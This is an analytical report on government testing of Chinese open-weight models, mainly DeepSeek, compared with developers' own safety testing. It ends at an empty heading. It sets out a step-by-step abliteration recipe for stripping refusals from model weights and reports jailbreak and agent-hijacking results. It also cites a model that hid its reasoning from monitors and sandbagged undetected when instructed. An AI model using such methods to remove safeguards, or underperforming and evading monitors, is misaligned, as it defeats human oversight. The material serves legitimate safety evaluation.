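# Government Testing of Foreign Open-Weight AI Models as a Substitute for Developers' Own Safety Testing

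## What developers test before release, and what open weights change

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. Since 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several of them and published the results, sometimes together with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its reports cover what the models can do, how easily an attacker can misuse them or turn them against their own users, and how often their answers repeat Chinese Communist Party positions.

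The companies that made these models had mostly published little safety testing of their own, so the government's reports raise two questions. Can a government's test replace testing that the developer did not do or did not publish? And how much did national-security aims shape what CAISI measured and how it described the results? Answering either question requires some idea of what thorough testing by a developer looks like. The fullest public record of such testing is the system card, a long document that the leading American laboratories publish with each major model.

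### Five jobs of in-house testing

In-house testing is safety testing that a developer does or commissions on its own model, normally before release. At a leading laboratory it consists of five jobs: measuring dangerous abilities, testing safeguards, looking for misaligned behaviour, fixing faults and retesting, and deciding on release and telling the public. Laboratories do not divide the work in quite this way, and one experiment often serves several purposes, but separating the jobs is useful because an outsider can do some of them far more easily than others.

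Tests of dangerous abilities measure how much a model could help someone do severe harm, usually with biological or chemical weapons or with hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At this level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards even when its own staff use the model.

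These tests can go wrong because a model that refuses a task looks much like one that can't do it. Laboratories avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" variant, a copy of the model with its safety training reduced or left out. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic used such a copy to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. The copy did better than the previous Opus model and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1, which is from Anthropic's most capable line.

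Safeguards come in two kinds, and the difference matters for open weights. A model-level safeguard is refusal behaviour trained into the weights. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that the host runs around the model. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse) with the production filters switched off, so the scores describe only the model-level safeguard. One test used a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and hacking. In another, automated attackers could read Astra's answers and change tactics over several turns. Astra passed this second test only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is a much stricter standard than an average. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of a hundred attempts only about 37% of the time.

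OpenAI also tested what CAISI calls agent hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in data that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. About one attack in 480 now works, compared with about one in 27 before.

Misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or going beyond what they authorised, is harder to test for because the worry is about what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In its most informative test of this, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which OpenAI's monitors partly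 rely on. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded.

Fixing faults and retesting is what separates a safety test from a measurement. OpenAI reran jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods against Astra, a practice software engineers call regression testing, and then tested it with its newest automated attackers. Half of the fixed set of prompts came from an attacker whose output the company had kept out of the training data, so a good score could not come simply from having seen those prompts in training. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. Only the owner of the training process can make such changes.

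The developer's last job is to decide who gets access to the model and when. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff in general could have it as a coding agent. Before launch, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first. The company also keeps informing the public after release. In the card's change log, it corrected its health-benchmark scores after finding a misconfigured test, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

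Developers' own testing also has gaps. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, compared nine companies in its July *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its panel of outside experts gave none of them better than a C+ for risk assessment. The panel criticized the leading companies because none had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship helps people cause harm, almost none had let an independent party audit its safety tests, and OpenAI had acknowledged that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. (The blocking tests for Astra came later.) Even so, the leaders' testing was much more extensive than anything most open-weight developers had published by that date.

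### What changes when the weights are public

"Open-weight" usually means that the developer has released the finished parameters but not the training data. Once people have downloaded the parameters, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, and a fault found later stays in every copy that its owner doesn't replace. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. An order like that makes sense only when users reach a model through servers that someone can switch off.

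Open weights also come without the developer's system-level safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If the weights became public, anyone who had them would in effect have Mythos. Similarly, a Chinese developer may filter its model carefully on its own website, but a user who downloads the weights gets none of those filters unless they build their own.

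That leaves the refusals trained into the model, and these come off cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for under $200, by training it a little further on harmful requests with compliant answers. Abliteration, which means altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests, can do without further training altogether. The usual recipe follows work by Andy Arditi and colleagues in 2024, who looked at 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. As a model reads a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. The steps are short:

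1. Run the model on a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, and record the internal state each time.
2. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction *r* that tracks refusal.
3. For every weight matrix *W* that writes into the internal state, replace *W* with *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*, which removes whatever part of its output points along *r*.

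After that, the model can no longer represent "I should refuse this" in the way it learned to, but most of its other abilities survive nearly intact. A high refusal score for an open-weight model therefore applies to the version its developer released, and is weak evidence of how the model will behave a week later, once a determined person has modified it.

Open-weight models are hard to safeguard but easy to inspect, because anyone with the weights can modify them. To test GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, outside researchers needed OpenAI to give them versions with reduced refusals and to turn off its content filter, according to the Future of Life Institute. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can make such a version itself. It can also look inside the model while it runs, repeat a test as often as it can afford, and publish whatever it finds. The developer does not see the questions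 and has no say over the write-up. The index's reviewers worried about testers' independence when the models are closed, noting that some developers pay their outside testers and that companies disclose little about the testers' freedom to publish.

But the outsider gets only the finished article. Four things stay with the developer:

- **Earlier versions.** Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the spring of 2026, including helpful-only ones. A series of snapshots can show when a behaviour appeared and what safety training did to it. Some open-weight developers also release a "base" model from before chat training, which helps, but it is one point on a long curve.
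- **Training data.** Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from a university centre that scores developers on disclosure, gives the company zero on 11 of its first 15 indicators, all of which concern data. Without the data an outsider can't check whether the questions in a public benchmark were in the training set, or whether the developer removed dangerous material.
- **Internal records.** These include logs of training and of how staff used the model.
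- **A say over release.** An outsider who finds something alarming in downloaded weights has found it too late to delay them.

Developers' internal records probably matter more than they first appear to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses four claims to argue that the company's models do not have some severe and pervasive hidden misalignment. Three of them draw, respectively, on experience with the company's earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, and the particular processes that produced the models in question. The fourth is an assessment of the models' behaviour, which is the only part that someone with only the weights could attempt to repeat. It is also the one that a model could spoil if it noticed it was being tested.

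### Government institutes and their agreements

Government AI institutes are small technical bodies that test advanced models on a state's behalf. They began in a position between developers and outside testers. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the international summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own, inside NIST, the same week. Both have since dropped "Safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

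The two institutes first tested closed models, with the developers' consent. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, on biology, hacking and software development. They could not block a release, but they could report their findings while the developer could still change the model, which gave them a small role in fixing problems as well as measuring them.

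The arrangement was still in place for GPT-5.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, CAISI tested the model's biological and hacking abilities, and UK AISI tested it on individual hacking tasks and on simulated networks, with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes). When a company has no such agreement, an institute gets its open-weight model when everyone else does, after the model is finished and public.

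### What Chinese developers had published

How much an institute's test adds depends on what was already public. The Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, covers three Chinese companies that release weights: DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. All three got an F for risk assessment, and none had published a safety framework, which states the risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a set threshold. The index also lists what each company disclosed about each model in relation to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, every entry is "Not Mentioned".

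Z.ai's GLM-5 is the odd case because the index records that the company released the same version on which it had run its final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of them. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real open-source software, but it used the score to promote the model's ability, whereas an American laboratory would have put it in its section on risk.

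The index also gave the French company Mistral an F for risk assessment and xAI a D-, so it is not a ranking of China against the West. It goes out of date quickly. It covers only current flagship models, which leaves out the safety results DeepSeek published in September 2025 for its older R1 model, and it closed before Z.ai and Moonshot published tests of their newer models.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders can't tell whether a developer that published no test results did no testing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. Chinese developers probably test more than they publish. China's rules for public generative AI services require security assessments before deployment, a national standard sets out how to do them, and penalties under the country's AI and data laws run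 up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company with a popular chatbot has almost certainly tested something. American developers publish partly because the law requires it. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

The Chinese standard mainly covers forbidden and discriminatory content, and the index's survey of Chinese law found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses weapons, self-improving AI or the other frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, but would require developers to evaluate only cyberattack risks. A Chinese developer that publishes no test results therefore probably tested thoroughly for what its regulator would punish and much less, perhaps hardly at all, for what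 CAISI worries about, though this is a guess. Private tests can still help a developer find and fix faults, but someone deciding whether to build on the downloaded model can't use results they haven't seen.

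## January to September 2025: DeepSeek R1 and the order to test Chinese models

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and it came close to the best model OpenAI then sold. In the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported a score of 79.8% on the 2024 round of AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Unlike OpenAI, which kept o1's weights private, DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model with almost no conditions. By September, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

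### What DeepSeek said at the launch

The January paper has no section on safety and reports no safety test results. It mentions safety in two places. One is its description of the last stage of training, when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. The reward models scored only the final answer for helpfulness, but scored the chain of thought as well for harmlessness, which was sensible because users can read R1's reasoning.

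The other mention of safety is in an explanation of a low score. R1 got 63.7% on a quiz of facts in Chinese, worse than DeepSeek's older V3 model. DeepSeek wrote that R1 had learned to refuse certain questions during "safety RL" and could have scored over 70% without that training. This estimated drop in quiz score is the only safety-related number in the paper. DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused, though it is natural to suspect political ones.

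DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. R1 itself has 671 billion, far too many for an ordinary computer, so the smaller models were the versions people could run at home. DeepSeek made them by training existing Alibaba and Meta models on 800,000 sample answers. It collected those answers before the harmlessness stage of R1's training and gave the small models no reinforcement learning of their own, so they did not directly learn any caution R1 gained in that stage. DeepSeek also published no safety results for them.

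American companies did not always do better that winter. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on January 31 with risk ratings, including "Medium" for how far it could act on its own. Three days later it released Deep Research, a research agent built on a stronger model, without a system card, as the newsletter *AISN #47* pointed out. OpenAI published the card some weeks later.

### Outsiders test R1

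Outside testers published their first results within two weeks of the release. Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security tools for AI systems, reported in January that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as likely to write insecure code. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) also rated R1 as highly vulnerable to producing material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These ratios are hard to interpret because they depend so much on o1's failure rate. If o1 failed one time in a hundred, R1 would still fail only 11 times in a hundred.

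Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used an automated method to turn them into jailbreaks. All 50 worked on R1. The same attack worked 96% of the time on the largest Llama 3.1 model, 86% on GPT-4o and 26% on an early version of o1. The sample is small, and a model that complied 94% of the time would still fail all 50 prompts about one time in twenty. Even so, R1 was clearly among the worst, and two well-known American models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, were not far from it.

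Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, trained the models further instead of changing the prompt. In *Illusory Safety*, they called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed", and said the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could train further through the developers' own services. All four models had this weakness in February 2025, but the developers of the three closed models could still screen customers' training data or withdraw the service.

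Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, also ran an early weapons-related test of R1. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast in February that R1 had done worse than any other model the company had tested at withholding hard-to-find information about biological weapons. He added that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet. Anthropic published no numbers, so nobody outside the company could check the claim.

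### DeepSeek's safety report, eight months later

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement contains a safety report of about ten pages, which DeepSeek may have written because of peer review. DeepSeek did at least some of the work after releasing R1 in January, since the report uses several benchmark scores taken from a public leaderboard in April and compares R1 with a Claude model that Anthropic launched in February.

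DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with the "risk control system" it uses on its own website. The system compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If a word matches, it sends the conversation to V3 along with eleven content rules, and if V3 finds a violation, the system can withdraw the answer. Someone who downloads R1 doesn't get this system.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harmful content, from religious discrimination to drug making, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o judged the answers, and DeepSeek found that GPT-4o agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time on a sample. The company then randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and ran the test again.

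| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek's own figures thus largely support the outside testers' findings. Under jailbreak, R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers about seven times as often as o1, which is not so far from the 11 times that Enkrypt AI reported. DeepSeek attributes this to open models lacking a filter when people run them locally, but V3 without a filter resisted jailbreaks far better. Something in the way DeepSeek turned the same base model into R1 probably made it easier to jailbreak, and the company did not investigate what it was.

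The filter works very well against the jailbreak templates, under which R1 with risk control declined to answer 87.3% of the time. But the templates leave the original question in place, probably including its keywords. An attacker who rephrases the question to avoid the listed words might never trigger the review, and DeepSeek did not report testing that.

DeepSeek described some of its results more favorably than its data justified. It wrote that R1 handles questions about crime "exceptionally well". With the filter, 6.6% of those answers were unsafe, but without it 28.9% were, which was worse than R1's average. On HarmBench, R1 alone got a safety score of 35%, which DeepSeek attributed to copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. But copyright requests make up only a quarter of the text prompts in the published benchmark, so unless DeepSeek used a different mix, they can't explain most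 of a 65% failure rate. When DeepSeek hid the chain of thought and scored only the final answer, the safety score rose to 58%, so much of the harmful material was in the reasoning.

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. R1 alone scored 74.2%, close to GPT-4o, on a scale that gives five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A model that refused every question would score 80%.

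The report was a step forward for a developer that had published nothing in January, and it included unflattering numbers. The supplement showed that jailbreaks worked on the downloadable R1 most of the time, two weeks before CAISI published a similar result. But the report covers only one of the five jobs of in-house testing, the testing of safeguards. DeepSeek did not measure whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, or how it behaved as an agent. It also did not report retraining R1 to fix the problems it found. It advised companies that build on R1 to add a filter like its own, which leaves the remaining safety work to the host.

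### Governments act against the app

The first official responses, in the winter of 2025, concerned data privacy rather than model safety. DeepSeek's chatbot sends what people type to servers in China, and its privacy policy, which Stanford CRFM quotes, allows the company to collect prompts, uploaded files, chat history, device identifiers and approximate location. On January 29 the security firm Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database that was open to the internet and contained chat histories. The next day Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company had told it that European law did not apply.

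Other governments followed within weeks. Australia told its agencies on February 4 to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from official systems and devices, and Texas and Taiwan imposed similar bans. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app from mid-February to late April at the privacy regulator's request. The regulator later found that the company had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In June the Berlin data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful.

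These measures had good reasons behind them, but they had almost nothing to do with the weights. Someone who runs R1 on their own hardware sends no data to DeepSeek. Microsoft offered R1 on its own cloud from January 29 and said it had tested the model for safety, but it published no results. In February the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original repeated the Chinese government's line. The Italian order was irrelevant to a bank or hospital using Microsoft's copy. Such a customer needed to know how the model itself behaved, and no government had yet published anything on that.

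### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name and new tasks

On June 3, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick promised that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI systems secure.

CAISI would continue much of the older work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and leading tests of abilities that threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The attention to other countries was new. The center would compare "U.S. and adversary AI systems", track the adoption of foreign ones, and assess the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including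 "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger planted during training. The statement doesn't mention China or DeepSeek by name.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Paulo Carvao, writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and competitiveness in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025). MacKenzie's notice for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Each is right about part of the institute's work. The tests that American developers had agreed to went on much as before, as the work on GPT-5.5 shows. But the institute had published nothing like the foreign assessments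 until then, and the same statement gave CAISI the task of ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". An evaluator with that task has a stake in how foreign models score, just as a laboratory has a stake when it tests its own model, though readers know to allow for the laboratory's interest.

### The Action Plan's instructions

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, told CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The words "as appropriate" let CAISI decide which results to publish.

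The instruction appears in a passage on free speech and American values. In the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the passage also orders the deletion of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, and requires federal agencies to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". The political test therefore began as a question about speech, which the White House grouped with its policies for American chatbots. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, connects the instruction to the growing popularity of Chinese models. In the next passage, the White House describes open-weight models in general as valuable to startups, researchers and organisations that can't send sensitive data to a vendor, and says that the best of them should be American.

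A separate section of the plan, on national security, sets out CAISI's wider duties. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed that section for recognising that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The section calls for government-led tests of frontier models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and warns of backdoors in adversaries' AI, as PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported. Its treatment of foreign systems closely follows the June statement.

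CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, described the evaluation as a response to the plan and repeated the list of tasks. Most of what CAISI has measured since then clearly comes from that list.

| Task given to CAISI in June and July 2025 | What CAISI later measured |
|---|---|
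| Party talking points and censorship | How often answers repeat party narratives, later called the CCP alignment score |
| Abilities of US and adversary systems | Benchmark scores beside those of American reference models (models tested alongside for comparison) |
| State of international competition | Cost of use, and later the capability lag in months |
| Adoption of foreign systems | Downloads from model-sharing sites |
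| Security flaws in adversaries' systems | Agent hijacking and jailbreaks |
| Backdoors and other covert behaviour | Nothing among the key findings of September 2025 |

Cost matches the two lists of tasks least well, since neither mentions prices. The lack of a backdoor result is less surprising given that a tester who doesn't know the trigger can try millions of prompts without hitting it. No reliable general method exists for finding the trigger in a large model, even with access to the weights.

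The wording also affected how CAISI framed familiar tests. A developer usually tests jailbreaks to learn whether its model could help someone do serious harm. In CAISI's instructions, jailbreak tests fit best under the danger of using an adversary's product. The same experiment can serve both purposes, but assessing the harm a model could enable requires estimating how useful its answers would be to an attacker, while assessing the danger of using it invites a comparison with American products.

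The tasks on foreign models omit several standard safety topics. They don't mention deception, or agents that go beyond what their users authorised. CAISI's general duties, which cover frontier models and developers that cooperate, include biological and chemical weapons, but the tasks concerning adversaries don't. CAISI was free to test Chinese models for these risks, since "capabilities" is a broad word, but none of the key findings in September concerns biology or chemistry. The tasks also omit the everyday harms that fill DeepSeek's own report, such as discrimination, self-harm and breaches of privacy. The tasks and the report hardly overlap except on jailbreaks.

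The instructions also end at publication. Neither document tells CAISI to report faults to the Chinese developer, retest a corrected version or set a score that a model must reach. The Action Plan calls the choice of whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer".

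## The September 2025 DeepSeek report: ability and cost

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, was the first comprehensive comparison by a government agency of the company's models with the leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Most of the evaluation concerned the models' performance and cost of use. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the other six dealt with security and political content. Some benchmarks were public, but CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on their questions.

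### The models and who ran them

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: the original R1; R1-0528, a late-May update; and V3.1, released on August 21. V3.1 was the most important. Fortune (2025) described it as priced to undercut GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched two weeks earlier, and reported that experts thought it matched GPT-5 on some benchmarks. The American reference models were GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 from May, and gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in early August.

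Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's paid service. The keyword filter on DeepSeek's website therefore did not affect the results, and DeepSeek could not give the testers a better version than the public gets. CAISI had to reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services because those models are closed. This difference matters little for a maths contest but more for the safety tests, where the developers' own filters could improve the closed models' results.

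Hosting a model for testing can also introduce errors, since a badly configured server can lower the model's scores. One check is to repeat a test for which the developer has published a score. CAISI's score for R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 72.6%, close to the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported in January, so a hosting mistake probably does not explain DeepSeek's low scores on other tests.

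### Where DeepSeek was behind

A few months later, NIST reprinted the scores for eight of the performance benchmarks, except GPT-5-mini's, in its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Hacking: Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
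| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Knowledge: MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| Science: GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| Maths: SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| Maths: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

DeepSeek was furthest behind in hacking. CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from hacking contests. The best American model scored 30 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and more than 33 points higher on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix real past bugs in open-source software, the gap was 12 points.

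NIST's announcement said that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in these two domains. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gave the range as 20% to 80%. These percentages are relative, since 66.7 is 22% more than 54.8 and 73.5 is 84% more than 40.0. Anyone who read "20% more" as 20 percentage points would overestimate the gap in software and underestimate the gap in hacking.

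The models were much closer on questions that can be answered in one go. V3.1 came within about a point of the best American score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, although all of these models scored about the same on it. V3.1 was five or six points behind on MMMLU, which tests general knowledge in many languages, and on SMT, a Stanford mathematics contest. The gap was wider on OTIS-AIME, a practice version of the AIME contest, where GPT-5 led by 14 points. On both maths contests and on GPQA, V3.1 was behind OpenAI but ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.

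DeepSeek was improving fastest in the kind of work where CAISI reported it was weak. R1 solved 25.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, and V3.1, released seven months later, solved 54.8%. Over the same period, the Cybench score rose from 16.7% to 40%.

For someone who needs downloadable weights, the comparison with gpt-oss probably matters most. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, by 12 points on SWE-bench, and lost on the two hacking tests. Part of the reason is size, since the larger version of gpt-oss has about 117 billion parameters and V3.1 has 671 billion. Still, the best open-weight model in CAISI's data was usually the Chinese one. NIST's announcement does not include this in its key findings and compares DeepSeek with the best American model, open or closed.

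### How far to trust the scores

DeepSeek had reported 66% on SWE-bench Verified for V3.1, in figures that the security company SPLX reprinted, and CAISI measured 54.8%. CAISI's scores for American models were also lower than their developers' scores, so the V3.1 gap alone doesn't show that DeepSeek inflated its claim or that CAISI's test was unfair to it. CAISI measured 63% for GPT-5, compared with the 74.9% OpenAI had announced, and 66.7% for Opus 4, compared with Anthropic's 72.5%. For R1-0528, CAISI's figure matched DeepSeek's to the decimal.

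According to Daily Security Review, CAISI attributed differences between its scores and other evaluators' to the agent software around the model, the token budget, the available tools, chance and variations in the dataset. In 2026 NIST acknowledged that CAISI's SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model performs in the best available setup. The comparison between models is more reliable, because CAISI's setup lowered the scores of GPT-5 and V3.1 by about the same amount.

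Another possible problem is that agents with internet access can look up the answers. NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge using a solution it found online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if these were three different challenges that GPT-5 could not have solved without looking up the answers, its score would fall by at most 7.5 points, leaving it far ahead of V3.1.

CAISI reported the hacking scores as a measure of performance, so V3.1's 40% on Cybench counted against DeepSeek. In a system card, a high score is instead a reason for stronger safeguards. In terms of misuse risk, V3.1's low score is reassuring, because an attacker would get less help from it than from GPT-5 without safeguards.

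This is only modestly good news, though, because a real attacker could strip out V3.1's refusals, train it further on hacking, and spend far more on each target than CAISI's budget allowed. CAISI could have estimated what such an attacker could achieve by testing a helpful-only copy of V3.1, but NIST's announcement mentions only the released models. CAISI's results are therefore a reasonable measure of what an ordinary user gets from V3.1 and a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get.

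### How CAISI compared costs

NIST's second key finding was that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. This was surprising given DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

CAISI's clearest public account of its procedure is in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), on a later model. The September comparison probably followed much the same steps:

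1. Choose an American match. CAISI drops the American models that do significantly worse on public benchmarks, and those that cost significantly more per token.
2. Give both models the same agent software and the same budget of "weighted" tokens. Vendors charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and weighting lets one limit cover both.
3. Keep only the tasks that both models solved.
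4. Work out what each model spent on those tasks at its developer's list prices, and compare the averages for each benchmark.

Restricting the comparison to tasks that both models solved prevents a model from looking cheap because it gives up early. But users also pay for failed attempts. If two models each cost ten cents per attempt, and one solves 80% of tasks while the other solves 50%, their costs would be equal under CAISI's method, although the first costs 12.5 cents per solved task and the second costs 20. The difference is small when the models are well matched, so the comparison depends heavily on which models are paired.

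List prices explain a good part of the 35%. V3.1 cost $0.60 per million tokens read and $1.70 per million written, according to *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, a page from a Princeton leaderboard for AI agents. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists GPT-5-mini at $0.25 and $2.00, which is much cheaper for reading and slightly more expensive for writing. An agent that reads a million tokens of code and writes 100,000 would cost 45 cents with GPT-5-mini and 77 cents with V3.1. A maths question with a short prompt and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 2 cents with GPT-5-mini and about 1.7 cents with V3.1. These estimates assume that both models use the same number of tokens, and they ignore vendors' discounts for rereading recent text. The average cost over 13 benchmarks therefore depends on how many of them are agent tasks.

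Another explanation, from Ticong, is that V3.1 lost its price advantage to extra passes, caused by its limit of 64,000 tokens of text at a time and its slower responses, which averaged 1.7 seconds against 1.2 for the leading American models. The limit could well have raised the cost, but slow responses would not have done so directly, because vendors charge by the token. The limit and the speed also depend partly on the company hosting the model. LLM Stats lists a limit of 131,000 tokens for R1, about twice the figure Ticong gave for V3.1.

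### What the 35% depends on

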